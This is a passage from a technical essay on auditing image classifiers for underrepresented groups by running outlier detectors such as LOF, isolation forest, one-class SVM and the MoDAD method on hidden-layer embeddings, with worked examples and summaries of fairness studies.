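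### Distances in hundreds of dimensions

Real layers have hundreds of units, which makes the distances between points much more alike. In a layer with two independent, normally distributed units, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random portraits averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 512 such units, the average rises to 32 but the standard deviation is still about 1, so almost every pair of portraits is about equally far apart.

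LOF separates outliers poorly when distances are similar, because its scores depend on ratios of distances. Breunig and colleagues proved that a point's score is at most its largest reachability distance divided by the smallest one among its neighbours, and derived a lower bound in the same way. If all reachability distances lay between 30 and 34, every score would lie between about 0.88 and 1.13.

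A portrait can be extreme on one unit without its distances to other portraits changing much, just as a group's trait can be hard to detect among hundreds of directions. If a portrait's activation on a single unit is 10 standard deviations above the mean, its average distance to other portraits rises only from 32 to 33.5. The *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* describes this as dilution.

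These figures are pessimistic because the units of a real layer are correlated, so the data effectively varies in fewer directions. Breunig and colleagues also ran LOF on 64-dimensional colour histograms of television pictures, and some images scored up to 7. This shows that LOF can still separate points when the data has clear clusters, such as pictures from one tennis match, although the histograms are raw image features rather than activations.

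In the one-class SVM, γ sets how quickly the similarity K falls with distance. In the example with 512 independent units, the squared distance between two portraits is about 1,024. With γ = 1, K is practically zero for every pair, so new portraits all get the same score. With γ = 1/512, the typical similarity is about 0.14, so the scores of new portraits can differ.

Robust covariance is difficult to use here because the covariance matrix of 512 units has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate. If the subset contains 512 portraits or fewer, the determinant of its covariance matrix is always zero, so the matrix has no inverse and every subset is equally compact by that measure. *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (2017) avoids this problem by mixing the estimated covariance matrix with a fixed matrix that has an inverse, but the scores then depend partly on the fixed matrix.

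Isolation forest doesn't use distances, but it can also dilute an outlier's signal. Each cut uses one of the 512 units. If a portrait stands out on only one unit, a path of eight cuts has about a 1.6% chance of including it, which amounts to one or two of the 100 trees. Even if a single cut isolated the portrait in those trees, its score would rise only from 0.500 to about 0.505. If the portrait stood out on 50 units, its path would include at least one of them in 56% of the trees.

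This may explain why sources disagree about isolation forest in high dimensions. Liu, Ting and Zhou report in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* that it works well even with many irrelevant attributes, whereas Alibi Detect's *Isolation Forest* documentation recommends it for tabular data of low to medium dimension. Irrelevant units interfere less with detection when an outlier has extreme values on many of the relevant units. An auditor who doesn't know what group to expect can't tell in advance whether its members will have such values.

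### Axes, scales and zeros

An isolation forest cuts an embedding along one axis at a time, and each axis is a single unit. Suppose a rare group is 10 standard deviations away from the rest of the data. If the whole shift is on one unit, a single cut can separate the group. If training spread the same distance evenly over 100 units, the group is only one standard deviation away on each, and no single cut separates it cleanly.

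Units can also differ in scale. If one unit's activations range from 0 to 50 and another's from 0 to 1, the first dominates the distances between points, even if the second carries the information about the group. This affects LOF and the one-class SVM, but not isolation forest, which draws each cut-off from the chosen unit's own range, or Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for variance.

| Detector | Do the scores change if one unit is multiplied by 10? | Do they change if the axes are rotated? |
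|---|---|---|
| LOF, with ordinary distance | Yes | No |
| Isolation forest | No | Yes |
| One-class SVM, with the similarity function above | Yes | No |
| Robust covariance, with MCD | No | No |

The usual remedy for unequal scales is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. But the layer applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so many units have an activation of exactly zero for most portraits. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 for five of 1,000 portraits and zero for the rest. Its standard deviation is only 0.07, so the five portraits each get a standardised value of about 14. This makes a rare group much easier to find if the unit responds to swimming goggles, but it gives the auditor five useless flags if the unit responds to a compression artefact. Without scaling, the unit would have almost no effect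 on the distances in either case.

Zeros affect isolation forest differently. If a subsample includes some of the five portraits, any cut on that unit separates them from all the others at once. But a subsample of 256 has a 23% chance of containing none of them, in which case the unit is constant in that tree and no cut can use it.

Some systems scale each embedding to length 1, which is different from standardising each unit. The squared distance between two such embeddings is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so ranking neighbours by distance or by cosine similarity gives the same order.

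### Fewer dimensions, and one class at a time

An auditor can reduce the number of dimensions before scoring. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most, and the auditor might keep the first 50 of 512. The covariance matrix then has only 1,275 distinct entries to estimate, and distances include less irrelevant variation. PCA also rotates the axes, so an isolation forest splits on combinations of units.

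However, a small group contributes little variance, so PCA may discard the direction that separates it. A group that makes up a fraction q of the data and lies a distance Δ from the rest adds q(1 − q)Δ² to the variance along that direction. If Δ is 4.4, a group of 5% adds about 0.92, but a group of 0.5% adds only about 0.10. PCA then keeps the direction only if the data also varies along it for other reasons.

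The auditor can check for such losses by reconstructing each embedding from the retained directions and measuring the error. A large error means the portrait is unusual in a direction that PCA dropped. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) describes a neural version called DeepAE, which trains a network to compress and restore the data and uses the reconstruction error as the outlier score. This assumes the majority is easier to compress than the outliers.

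Separating the classes before scoring also changes what the detectors measure. Robust covariance measures each portrait's distance from the centre of its own class, and LOF finds neighbours only among portraits with the same label. Robust covariance benefits most, because it assumes the data form a single cloud, which is wrong if smiling and non-smiling portraits form two. The centre of the combined data could then lie in the gap between them, and a portrait there would get a very low outlier score even with hardly any others nearby.

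Fitting a separate detector for each class leaves less data for each one. If 480 of 1,000 portraits show smiles, the covariance matrix for the smiling class in a 512-unit layer has no inverse, so the auditor has to apply PCA or regularise the matrix. Class labels may also be wrong. A smiling portrait mislabelled "not smiling" is likely to look like an outlier in its assigned class, even though nothing but the label is unusual.

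Scores from different classes may not be comparable. If the auditor pools them and flags the highest 5%, most of the flags may come from the class whose scores vary more. Flagging the top 5% within each class prevents this, but assumes that both classes contain the same share of interesting cases.

### Extended and deep isolation forests

Cutting parallel to the axes causes another error, which Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) demonstrated in *Extended Isolation Forest* with simulated two-dimensional data. They placed one cluster around (0, 10) and another around (10, 0). The standard algorithm also gave low outlier scores near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there was no data. Many points have a first coordinate near 0 and many others have a second coordinate near 0, so cuts in both directions bunch up around 0 and cross near (0, 0). A point there passes through many cuts before the algorithm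 isolates it.

Something similar could happen in an embedding. The standard forest would tend to score a portrait as ordinary even if it combines two activations that are each common in a different part of the data but rare together.

Hariri and colleagues replaced the axis-parallel cuts with cuts at random angles. Each cut is perpendicular to a random direction n and passes through a random point p, and an embedding x goes to one side if (x − p) · n ≤ 0. They trained both versions on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.999 on the two clusters and from 0.809 to 0.924 on points scattered around a wave-shaped curve. They designed these datasets to expose the fault, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much random angles would help on other data.

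Slanted cuts don't solve the dilution problem. In 512 standardised dimensions, a random direction typically gives each unit a weight of only about 0.044. A portrait that is 10 standard deviations out on one unit is then only about 0.44 standard deviations out along the direction of the cut. The unusual unit therefore affects each cut slightly, but hardly any cut isolates the portrait.

Slanted cuts also make the forest sensitive to the units' scales, and Hariri and colleagues note that standard cuts would probably work better if one dimension had a far wider range than the others. Hîji points out that as the number of dimensions grows, the random point p more often puts the cut outside the data, leaving one side empty. The generalised isolation forest avoids this by first projecting the data onto n and then picking a cut-off between the lowest and highest projected values, so both sides always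 contain points.

Slanted cuts are still straight, and some outliers need curved boundaries. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of anomalies inside a ring of normal points. The anomalies have ordinary values on both axes, and a single straight cut can't separate them from the ring. Deep isolation forest passes the data through several neural networks with random weights and builds ordinary isolation trees on each network's output. A straight cut in one of these new spaces corresponds to a curved cut in the original space, and some of the spaces may happen to make the anomalies easier to isolate. The score depends on both the number of cuts needed to isolate a point and the point's distance from each cut-off.

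"Deep" in the name refers to these untrained random networks, not to the hidden layers of the classifier under audit. Xu and colleagues report clear improvements over earlier isolation methods on tabular, graph and time-series data. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies the method to traffic situations. An auditor could also run it on a classifier's embeddings, but results on other kinds of data are weak evidence that it would find rare groups in embeddings.

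### Choosing the settings without labels

An auditor without group labels can't test which settings find the group best, so they have to choose settings in advance or rely on rules of thumb.

The main choice in LOF is k, which can determine whether the outlier gets the highest score. With k = 3, the portrait at 10 scores 3.1 instead of 5.0. With k = 4, it scores 0.96, lower than the portrait at 3, which scores 1.07. Each of the other four portraits has only three close neighbours, so the outlier becomes its fourth, which makes all the densities similar.

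Breunig and colleagues recommend a k of at least 10, because smaller values can give some points scores well above 1 even in evenly spread data. The upper limit should be the size of the largest set of nearby points that the auditor would still want to treat as outliers, because members of a group larger than k can score as normal. Since an auditor looking for an unknown group doesn't know its size, Breunig and colleagues compute LOF for a range of k. They rank each point by its highest score, because taking the average or minimum could weaken or erase a high score. Weka's *public class LOF*, part of an open-source machine-learning package, uses a range of 10 to 40 by default.

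The auditor also needs a score threshold, and one that works on one dataset may not suit another. In the first of Breunig and colleagues' tests on ice hockey statistics, the strongest outlier had a LOF of 2.4, far below the maximum of 7 for the television pictures. A threshold of 3 would have flagged no players in that test. Isolation forest scores have a fixed range, but the algorithm doesn't determine how far above 0.5 a point must score to count as an outlier.

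Statistical theory gives a threshold for robust covariance. If the data is normally distributed, squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution, and only 2.5% of portraits should exceed its 97.5th percentile. That percentile is 7.4 in two dimensions and about 577 in 512 dimensions, where the average squared distance is 512. Activations with many zeros are far from normal, so the actual share above the threshold could be very different.

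Auditors often assume that a certain share of the data consists of outliers. For LOF and isolation forest, this assumption changes the cut-off but not the scores. The one-class SVM uses ν to fit its boundary, so changing ν can also change the order of the scores. The size of the MCD subset, h, has a similar effect because it determines which portraits define the centre.

Researchers can make the assumed share of outliers correct by adjusting the dataset to match it. *Fair Outlier Detection Based on Adversarial Representation Learning* (2022) describes AFLOF, which trains a network to compress records while hiding a sensitive attribute, then runs LOF on the compressed versions. The researchers adjusted the datasets so that outliers made up 5% of every group, then measured fairness on the 5% of records with the highest scores.

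An auditor of an unlabelled collection has no such guarantee. If they flag the top 5% of 1,000 portraits, they get 50 whether or not the collection contains a minority that the network handles badly. Precision can't exceed 40% if the minority has 20 members, and recall can't exceed 25% if it has 200. If there is no such minority, someone looking through the 50 portraits may still find a shared trait by chance.

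## How a group's size, spread and clustering change its scores

An outlier detector scores each portrait separately, but an auditor is looking for a group, whose members can lower each other's scores by lying close together. This effect is called masking, and *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) calls the points involved clustered anomalies.

### Masking

Suppose again that a layer has only one unit. Four majority portraits have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and three minority portraits have activations of 10, 11 and 12. The portrait at 10 had an LOF score of 5.0 with k = 2 when it was the only minority portrait. With the other two present, its score drops to 0.88.

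| k | LOF of the majority (0, 1, 2, 3) | LOF of the minority (10, 11, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.88, 1.33, 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92, 1.10, 1.10, 0.92 | 1.81, 1.81, 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 1.03 | 0.97, 1.01, 1.04 |

With k = 2, the two neighbours of each minority portrait are the other minority portraits, whose surroundings are about as dense as its own. With k = 3, the third neighbour is the majority portrait at 3, which lies in a much denser region, so all three minority scores rise. Each majority portrait has only three others nearby, so with k = 4 its fourth neighbour is the minority portrait at 10, and the difference in density disappears.

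Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised case in which distances within each cluster are about equal. They conclude that LOF can find a tight cluster of outliers only if k is larger than the number of points in the cluster and smaller than the number of ordinary points. Their lower limit is slightly too strict, because a point is not its own neighbour and so k = 3 is enough to find a group of three. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) likewise interprets k as the maximum size of a "micro cluster", above which a cluster counts as typical.

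Their proof also leads to a useful approximation. Suppose m of a portrait's k nearest neighbours belong to its own group and the rest to the majority. If Δ is the distance from the group to the majority and d is the typical distance within the majority, then

LOF ≈ m/k + (1 − m/k) × Δ/d.

In the example with k = 3, m is 2 and the average Δ is 8. The neighbour at 3 has an average reachability distance of about 2.3 within the majority, so the score is 1.81. If k is so small that all k neighbours are in the group, m equals k and the score is 1, however far the group is from the majority.

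For a tight group of 20 with Δ/d = 5, the score is 1 at k = 10, about 2.0 at k = 25 and about 3.1 at k = 40. Weka's default range of 10 to 40 would therefore find this group. The same range would miss a tight group of 50, because even at k = 40 all of a member's neighbours would be in the group. The range has to reach the size of the largest group the auditor wants to find.

Isolation forest is also vulnerable to masking. If the trees use all the points, isolating the portrait at 10 takes 1.3 cuts on average when it is the only minority portrait, but 2.8 when the portraits at 11 and 12 are present. The majority portrait at 0 then takes 2.7 cuts, so it looks more unusual than two of the three minority portraits.

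Subsampling can reduce the problem by leaving fewer of the group's members in each subsample. A subsample of 256 portraits contains on average only 1.3 members of a group of 50 when drawn from 10,000 portraits, but about 13 when drawn from 1,000. *PIDForest* (2019) tested this on 1,000 simulated points in 10 dimensions, with an anomaly repeated many times. Isolation forest caught the repeated points when its subsamples were small, but they became hard to isolate as the subsamples grew.

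*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) shows that isolation forest detects every member of a cluster of n anomalies at the edge of the data only if the gap between the cluster and the ordinary points exceeds a threshold proportional to n², so doubling the group's size quadruples the required gap. For a detector based on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, the threshold is proportional to k. Since k has to grow with the group, the required gap grows roughly in proportion to the group's size.

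### A simulation with two groups

Ding and colleagues studied how a group's size, spread and clustering affect its flag rate. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people, each described by 15 features. Five features reveal which group a person belongs to, with a mean of 5 in one group and 20 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Another five relate to risk, and the last five are irrelevant.

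In each group, 5% or 10% of people are true outliers, who represent risky people such as fraudsters. In one version of the data, the true outliers form clusters because their average on the risk features is 3 instead of 0. In the other, they are scattered, with 3 to 15 times the usual variance on some of the risk features.

The researchers then altered one of the groups in four ways, one at a time:

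- They removed up to 80% of its members at random.
- They removed up to 80% of its true outliers, but no one else.
- They increased the variance of its features, as noisy measurements would, or shifted the average of its risk features.
- They gave up to 40% of its members some of the other group's identifying features, which broke the group into small clusters.

They tested LOF, isolation forest, DeepAE and FairOD. The last of these comes from Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, and modifies an autoencoder so that it flags different groups at similar rates. Each detector flagged as many people as there were true outliers. For clustered outliers, the altered group fared as follows:

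| Change to the group | LOF | Isolation forest | DeepAE | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | Flagged less | Flagged much more | Flagged more | Flagged about equally |
| Fewer true outliers | Too many flags for its number of true outliers | Same | Same | Same |
| More variance | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| Small clusters | Flagged far more | Flagged slightly more | Flagged more | Similar flag rate, but more false alarms |

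Increasing one group's variance had a much larger effect when the true outliers were scattered. Ordinary members of the noisier group then also had extreme values, and all four detectors became less accurate and treated the groups unequally. Shifting the average of the risk features had no notable effect, because the groups were already far apart on other features.

The researchers used the true labels to choose the settings of every detector except isolation forest, which kept its defaults. This was a reasonable way to rule out bad settings as the cause of unequal treatment, but it makes the results optimistic for an auditor without labels. In the experiment with small clusters, the best k for LOF was 240 when the true outliers were clustered, and 10 or 20 when they were scattered.

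### Why thinning a group has opposite effects

The first of the paper's propositions explains why LOF flags a sparser group less. Suppose two groups are the same size and have equally many true outliers, O, in a cluster at the same distance Δ from the group's ordinary members. The typical distance between neighbours is d in the denser group and D in the sparser one, with D > d. If k is larger than the number of true outliers, |O|, their expected scores are

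denser group: |O|/k + (1 − |O|/k) × Δ/d

sparser group: |O|/k + (1 − |O|/k) × Δ/D.

The second score is lower because D is larger than d. With |O|/k = 0.5, Δ = 6, d = 1 and D = 3, the scores are 3.5 and 1.5. If D equals Δ, the sparser group's true outliers score 1, and LOF can't distinguish them from ordinary members.

Proposition 2 concerns isolation forest, which places its cuts at random within the range R of a feature. The probability that a cut falls between two neighbouring true outliers is d/R in the denser group and D/R in the sparser one, or 3.3% and 10% if R is 30. The probability that a cut falls between the true outliers and the ordinary members is Δ/R in both groups. The trees therefore isolate true outliers in the sparser group sooner and give them higher scores. The sparser group's ordinary members also get higher scores for the same reason, which explains the false alarms.

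Ding and colleagues also argue that this difference grows with the number of features, but their proof is unconvincing. It multiplies the probabilities for all features together, whereas a standard isolation forest cuts one feature at a time. It also treats the denominator as roughly constant, even though that too is a product over the features. The proposition is therefore weak evidence about layers with hundreds of units.

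The result for LOF also depends on the thinned group staying larger than k. After losing 80% of its members, the group still had about 200 people, and the best k was 154, so LOF could compare each member only with others in the same group. If the group had shrunk to 50 people with the same k, about two thirds of each member's neighbours would have come from the other group. The two groups are about six times as far apart as typical members of the same group, so the approximation above gives a score of about 4.5, and LOF would have flagged the rare group heavily.

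### When a group consists of small clusters

A broad label such as "Asian" or "Hispanic" can cover many distinct populations, so a protected group may consist of several small clusters. In the simulation, LOF flagged more of these clusters as the group split further, and eventually stopped flagging anyone in the other group.

Under the approximation, with k = 240 and Δ/d = 5, a cluster of 100 true outliers scores about 3.4 and a cluster of 50 ordinary people scores about 4.2. The smaller cluster scores higher because more of its members' neighbours lie outside it. Ding and colleagues state the general result in their third proposition. If k exceeds the size of both clusters and the ordinary cluster is smaller, its members score higher than the true outliers.

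Isolation forest was steadier because it doesn't use all the features at once. A cut on a risk feature can separate true outliers from everyone else, whichever small cluster they belong to. If the forest picks features at random, a path of eight cuts has only about a 4% chance of avoiding all five risk features. This helps someone trying to catch fraudsters, but an auditor looking for the small clusters themselves would do better with LOF, if k is large enough.

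### A fault in fraud detection, a signal in an audit

Researchers on fair outlier detection consider it a fault when a detector flags minorities too often. Shekhar and colleagues distinguish statistical minorities, meaning rare samples, from societal minorities, such as ethnic groups. A detector that looks for rare samples may flag members of a societal minority even when they are no more likely to commit fraud. Investigators then check innocent people more often, and another model that uses their findings as training labels can amplify the imbalance.

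An auditor looking for an unlabelled group wants the same imbalance, because if a detector flags a minority far more often than the majority, the flagged cases can lead the auditor to the minority. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) counts such an imbalance as a success. Its method measures sensitivity to perturbations instead of looking for outlying embeddings. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background is spuriously correlated with the type of bird, it flagged about 70% of the images in the two bias-conflicting groups, but only 7.3% and 3.5% in the two bias-aligned groups. Precision was only 36.6%, since 293 of the 462 flagged images came from the majority. The paper considers this acceptable because a false alarm only gives an ordinary image more weight in training, but a false alarm about fraud does a person much more harm.

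In simulations, Shekhar and colleagues started with two groups of equal size and made one progressively smaller relative to the other. The smaller group's outlier scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the larger group's.

In another simulation, with 2,000 majority and 400 minority members, an ordinary autoencoder flagged 2.6% of the majority and 12.8% of the minority, a disparate impact ratio of about 4.9. Roughly half of the flagged people belonged to the minority, although it was only a sixth of the data. But recall was just 12.8%, so an auditor who reviewed the flagged people would see only a small part of the group.

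Size alone doesn't produce this effect, because a small group's features must also differ from the majority's. When the researchers randomly split a dataset of internet advertisements into a majority and a minority, in a ratio of four to one, the autoencoder flagged 2.9% of the majority and 3.2% of the minority.

FairOD reduces the imbalance by adding two terms to the autoencoder's loss. The first penalises correlation between outlier scores and group membership. The second keeps the ranking within each group close to that of the ordinary autoencoder, because a detector could otherwise equalise flag rates by flagging people at random. In the simulation with 400 minority members, FairOD flagged 5.0% of each group. An auditor without group labels couldn't use FairOD, because it needs them during training. It would also remove the signal the auditor was looking for.

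### What FairLOF corrects

Padmanabhan and Abraham's *FairLOF* (2021) explains how LOF can overflag a minority even when its members don't form a cluster. Suppose a dataset is 75% male, and the distance measure tends to place people of the same gender closer together. Even if a man and a woman are equally unusual, the man has many other men nearby, while more of the woman's neighbours are of the opposite gender and so tend to be further away. Her surroundings are therefore less dense, and her LOF score is higher.

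They also describe the opposite case. If someone designs the distance measure with only the main groups in mind, a small minority may end up in a tight cluster in one corner of the space, where LOF can't pick it out. Both cases are possible in a hidden layer, so an auditor can't assume that belonging to a minority raises a person's score.

FairLOF corrects the distances before computing the scores. For one sensitive attribute, when LOF underflags the largest group, it multiplies a person's k-distance by

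1 − λ × W × P × V.

V is the share of the person's neighbours who belong to other groups, and P is the share of the dataset that belongs to the person's own group. W is a constant plus the amount by which LOF underrepresents the largest group among the people it flags, and λ sets the strength of the correction. FairLOF also shortens the distances between people from different groups. If LOF overrepresents the largest group, FairLOF reverses the corrections.

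With λ = 0.5 and W = 1.15, a woman in a dataset that is 25% female, with four men among her five neighbours, has her k-distance reduced by 11.5%. For someone in a group that makes up 1% of the data, the reduction is at most about 0.6%. The researchers included P to avoid overcorrecting very small groups, but it almost removes the correction for people in the smallest groups.

FairLOF was tested on five datasets of census, credit, education and Twitter records. With λ chosen so that the flagged set had a Jaccard similarity (the number of people in both sets divided by the number in either) of about 0.9 with LOF's, the difference in make-up between the flagged set and the whole dataset shrank by about a third on average. All of these tests used k = 5, so they provide little evidence about minorities that form tight clusters of more than five people.

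### What would have to hold for embeddings

The experiments with LOF, isolation forest and autoencoders used simulated features or raw data, not embeddings from a trained classifier. Their results would carry over only if the group were clearly separate in the embedding space. In Ding and colleagues' simulation, members of different groups are about 34 apart on average, while members of the same group are 5.5 apart. In the earlier invented embedding with 768 directions, where a trait shifts the group by 4.4 along one of them, both distances are about 39. Δ/d is therefore close to 1, so LOF scores stay close to 1 whatever k the auditor chooses.

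The effect of having few examples would also have to be similar. Removing people from the simulation doesn't move anyone else, and the same is true of frozen embeddings from a pretrained model. But if a developer removes some of a group's portraits before training a classifier, the features change and the group's remaining members may move. They could scatter, which would tend to raise their isolation forest scores, or crowd together, which would tend to lower them.

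Finally, the auditor would have to find suitable settings without labels. Computing LOF over a wide range of k can help. A tight, distant group should score near 1 while k is smaller than the group, and its scores should rise once k exceeds its size. If the scores of many portraits begin to rise at about the same k, those portraits may belong to one cluster of roughly that size, and the auditor can inspect them together.

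## Treating samples that break a learned bias as anomalies

An auditor can't change where a finished classifier places rare cases, but can train a second network on the same data to make some of them stand out. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2025; first posted July 2024) proposed one such method, MoDAD. It deliberately trains a network to rely on a spurious correlation, then runs an outlier detector on the network's last hidden layer. Samples that share the feature the network relies on (bias-aligned samples) should have embeddings that lie close together, so samples that lack it (bias-conflicting samples) should appear as outliers.

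### Keeping a network biased

Ordinary training doesn't suit this purpose, because the network eventually memorises the bias-conflicting samples and their embeddings stop looking unusual. Pastore and colleagues therefore replace the usual loss, −log p, with generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability assigned to the correct label, and the researcher chooses q between 0 and 1. GCE approaches −log p as q approaches 0, and equals 1 − p when q = 1. The GCE loss for a confident mistake is at most 1/q, whereas −log p grows without limit as p approaches 0.

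The gradient of GCE equals the gradient of the usual loss multiplied by p^q, so in the smile classifier, the factor that determines how strongly training moves an embedding changes from 1 − p to p^q(1 − p). Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training images follow a spurious correlation and have p = 0.99, while 50 break it and have p = 0.01. Under the usual loss, the factors add up to 9.5 for the majority and 49.5 for the minority, so further training mostly corrects the minority. Under GCE with q = 0.7, they add up to 9.4 and 2.0, so training does little to correct the images the network gets badly wrong.

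GCE was originally a way to train networks despite wrong labels. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) explains that it lets a network fit the easy, correctly labelled samples first and memorise the others only slowly. Auditors may therefore mistake mislabelled portraits for bias-conflicting ones, because both have a low p and GCE treats them the same way.

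GCE amplifies whatever the network learns first, so the spurious correlation has to be easier to learn than the task. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits, 99% of which had the colour assigned to their digit. A network trained to recognise the digits was right only 50.3% of the time on unbiased test data, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When they trained a network to recognise the colours in the same images, the bias barely changed its accuracy, because colour is easier to learn than shape. They call colour a malignant bias in the digit task and shape a benign bias in the colour task.

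The training losses also differed. With a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned samples quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting samples rose at first and fell only after that. With a benign bias, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. The chest X-ray study found the same asymmetry. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which data source an X-ray came from, but a network trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia.

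A method that relies on GCE can therefore miss a rare combination of traits if that combination breaks a benign correlation. This matters less when auditing for harm, since a benign bias doesn't lower accuracy.

### From embeddings to flags

MoDAD finds bias-conflicting samples as follows:

1. Train a network with GCE for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Pastore and colleagues used between 30 and 100, depending on the dataset. If the classes differ in size, draw samples so that each class appears equally often.
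2. Extract the embeddings from the last hidden layer. The researchers added this layer themselves, between a standard image network called a ResNet and the output. It has 128 units, followed by ReLU.
3. For each class, fit a separate one-class SVM to the embeddings of the training images that the network classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images gives the SVM a cleaner sample of the bias-aligned majority.
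4. Score all the training images in the class, including those that the network misclassified.
5. Flag the share α of the class with the highest outlier scores.

If a class has n training images and the network classifies c of them correctly, then

α = ½ × (n − c)/n.

If the network misclassifies 60 of the 1,000 images in a class, MoDAD flags the 30 most unusual images in the class, whether or not they are among the 60. It uses the network's errors to set how many images to flag and the SVM to select them.

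Under this rule, a network that also makes some ordinary mistakes is more useful than one that is wrong only on bias-conflicting images. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images break the bias, and the network misclassifies exactly those 50. MoDAD then flags only 25 images, so recall can't exceed 50% and F1 can't exceed 0.67. To reach an F1 of 0.81 in such a class, it would have to flag at least 34 images, which requires at least 68 errors.

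### How well MoDAD identifies the samples

Pastore and colleagues measured F1 on three datasets with known bias labels. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and most pictures of any one kind share a corruption, such as snow, fog or pixelation. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. BFFHQ contains faces labelled young or old. In its training set, almost all the young faces are women and almost all the old ones are men.

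| Dataset | Share of training images that follow the bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.81 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 0.80 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 0.68 |
| Waterbirds | 95% | 0.70 |
| BFFHQ | 99.5% | 0.75 |

These are good results, given that only about 96 of BFFHQ's 19,200 training faces are bias-conflicting. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.75 would mean finding 72 of them with 24 false alarms. An auditor could easily look through the 96 flagged faces and notice that those labelled old are mostly women and those labelled young are mostly men.

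The minority groups in BFFHQ are old women and young men. Neither women nor old people are rare in the dataset. Like the husky on snow, an old woman is unusual only within her class, so MoDAD fits a separate SVM for each class.

Corrupted CIFAR-10 is a less realistic test of whether an auditor could find a group. A bias-conflicting picture of a cat can have any of the nine corruptions typical of other classes. If 5% of a class's 5,000 training pictures break the bias, an even spread would give each corruption about 28 of those 250 pictures. The 250 pictures have little in common apart from lacking the usual corruption, so they are a less coherent group than BFFHQ's old women.

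### Retraining with the flagged samples

The second half of MoDAD corrects the bias. Pastore and colleagues take another network, trained on the same data with the ordinary loss, and continue training it on batches that contain about as many flagged as unflagged images. They then add three altered copies of each flagged image, so flagged images outnumber the others by about four to one.

They start from the ordinary network rather than the GCE network because the GCE network's bias is harder to undo. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 95% correlation, accuracy was 50.5% when they started from the ordinary network and 38.4% when they started from the GCE network.

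On BFFHQ, accuracy on bias-conflicting test faces (old women and young men) rose from 60.13% to 68.33%. Half of the 1,000 test faces are bias-conflicting, so the network classified about 41 more of those 500 correctly. Overall accuracy rose from 79.8% to 83.5%, which implies that accuracy on bias-aligned faces fell slightly, from about 99.4% to 98.7%. The network still misclassified almost a third of the bias-conflicting faces.

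On Waterbirds, accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose from 84.3% to 89.4%. On BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 69.8%. BAR's training photographs mostly show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock, while many test photographs show it in a different one, such as on ice. BAR has no labels for which images break the bias, so the F1 of the detection step is unknown there.

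The researchers also retrained with the true bias labels of Corrupted CIFAR-10, which shows how much accuracy the detector's mistakes cost:

| Share following the bias | No debiasing | MoDAD | True bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.88% | 50.48% | 53.84% |
| 98% | 30.37% | 41.27% | 45.47% |
| 99.5% | 21.43% | 27.26% | 35.98% |

MoDAD achieves 76% of the improvement that the true labels make possible when the correlation is 95%, but only 40% when it is 99.5%. At the higher correlation, its F1 is lower and each bias-conflicting picture it misses is a larger share of the few available.

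Even the true labels don't remove the bias. Nam and colleagues reached 80% accuracy on a similar dataset by training on corrupted pictures that had no spurious correlation. A developer who learns which group is missing would probably gain more from collecting new pictures than from repeating existing ones.

### The choice of detector

Pastore and colleagues replaced the one-class SVM with three other detectors on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 95% correlation. They measured the accuracy of the retrained network:

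| Detector | Accuracy | Gain over no debiasing | Share of the one-class SVM's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 39.88% | – | – |
| Robust covariance | 44.34% | 4.5 points | 42% |
| Isolation forest | 44.95% | 5.1 points | 48% |
| LOF | 49.10% | 9.2 points | 87% |
| One-class SVM | 50.48% | 10.6 points | 100% |

The paper describes the effect of changing the detector as modest, and concludes that the idea of treating bias-conflicting samples as anomalies doesn't depend on the choice of detector. All four detectors improved on ordinary training, which supports the general idea. But the choice matters a great deal in practice, because isolation forest and robust covariance lost more than half of the gain, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

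At 98% and 99.5% correlation, the other detectors were 2 to 3 points behind the one-class SVM. The gap is smaller, but the SVM gained only 5.8 points at 99.5%, so losing 3 points would again remove about half of the improvement.

The geometry of the layer may explain the ranking. Because many activations are zero, a class is unlikely to form the elliptical cloud that robust covariance assumes. Isolation forest splits on one unit at a time, which works badly if the bias is spread over many units. These explanations are untested, since the comparison measured accuracy after retraining, not how well each detector identified the samples.

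LOF might also do worse on BFFHQ. Each class has only one kind of bias-conflicting face, with about 48 examples if the classes are equal in size. If the old women's embeddings lie close together, LOF with k below 48 could score them as ordinary. The bias-conflicting pictures in a class of Corrupted CIFAR-10 are less likely to form one tight cluster because they have nine different corruptions.

### The threshold

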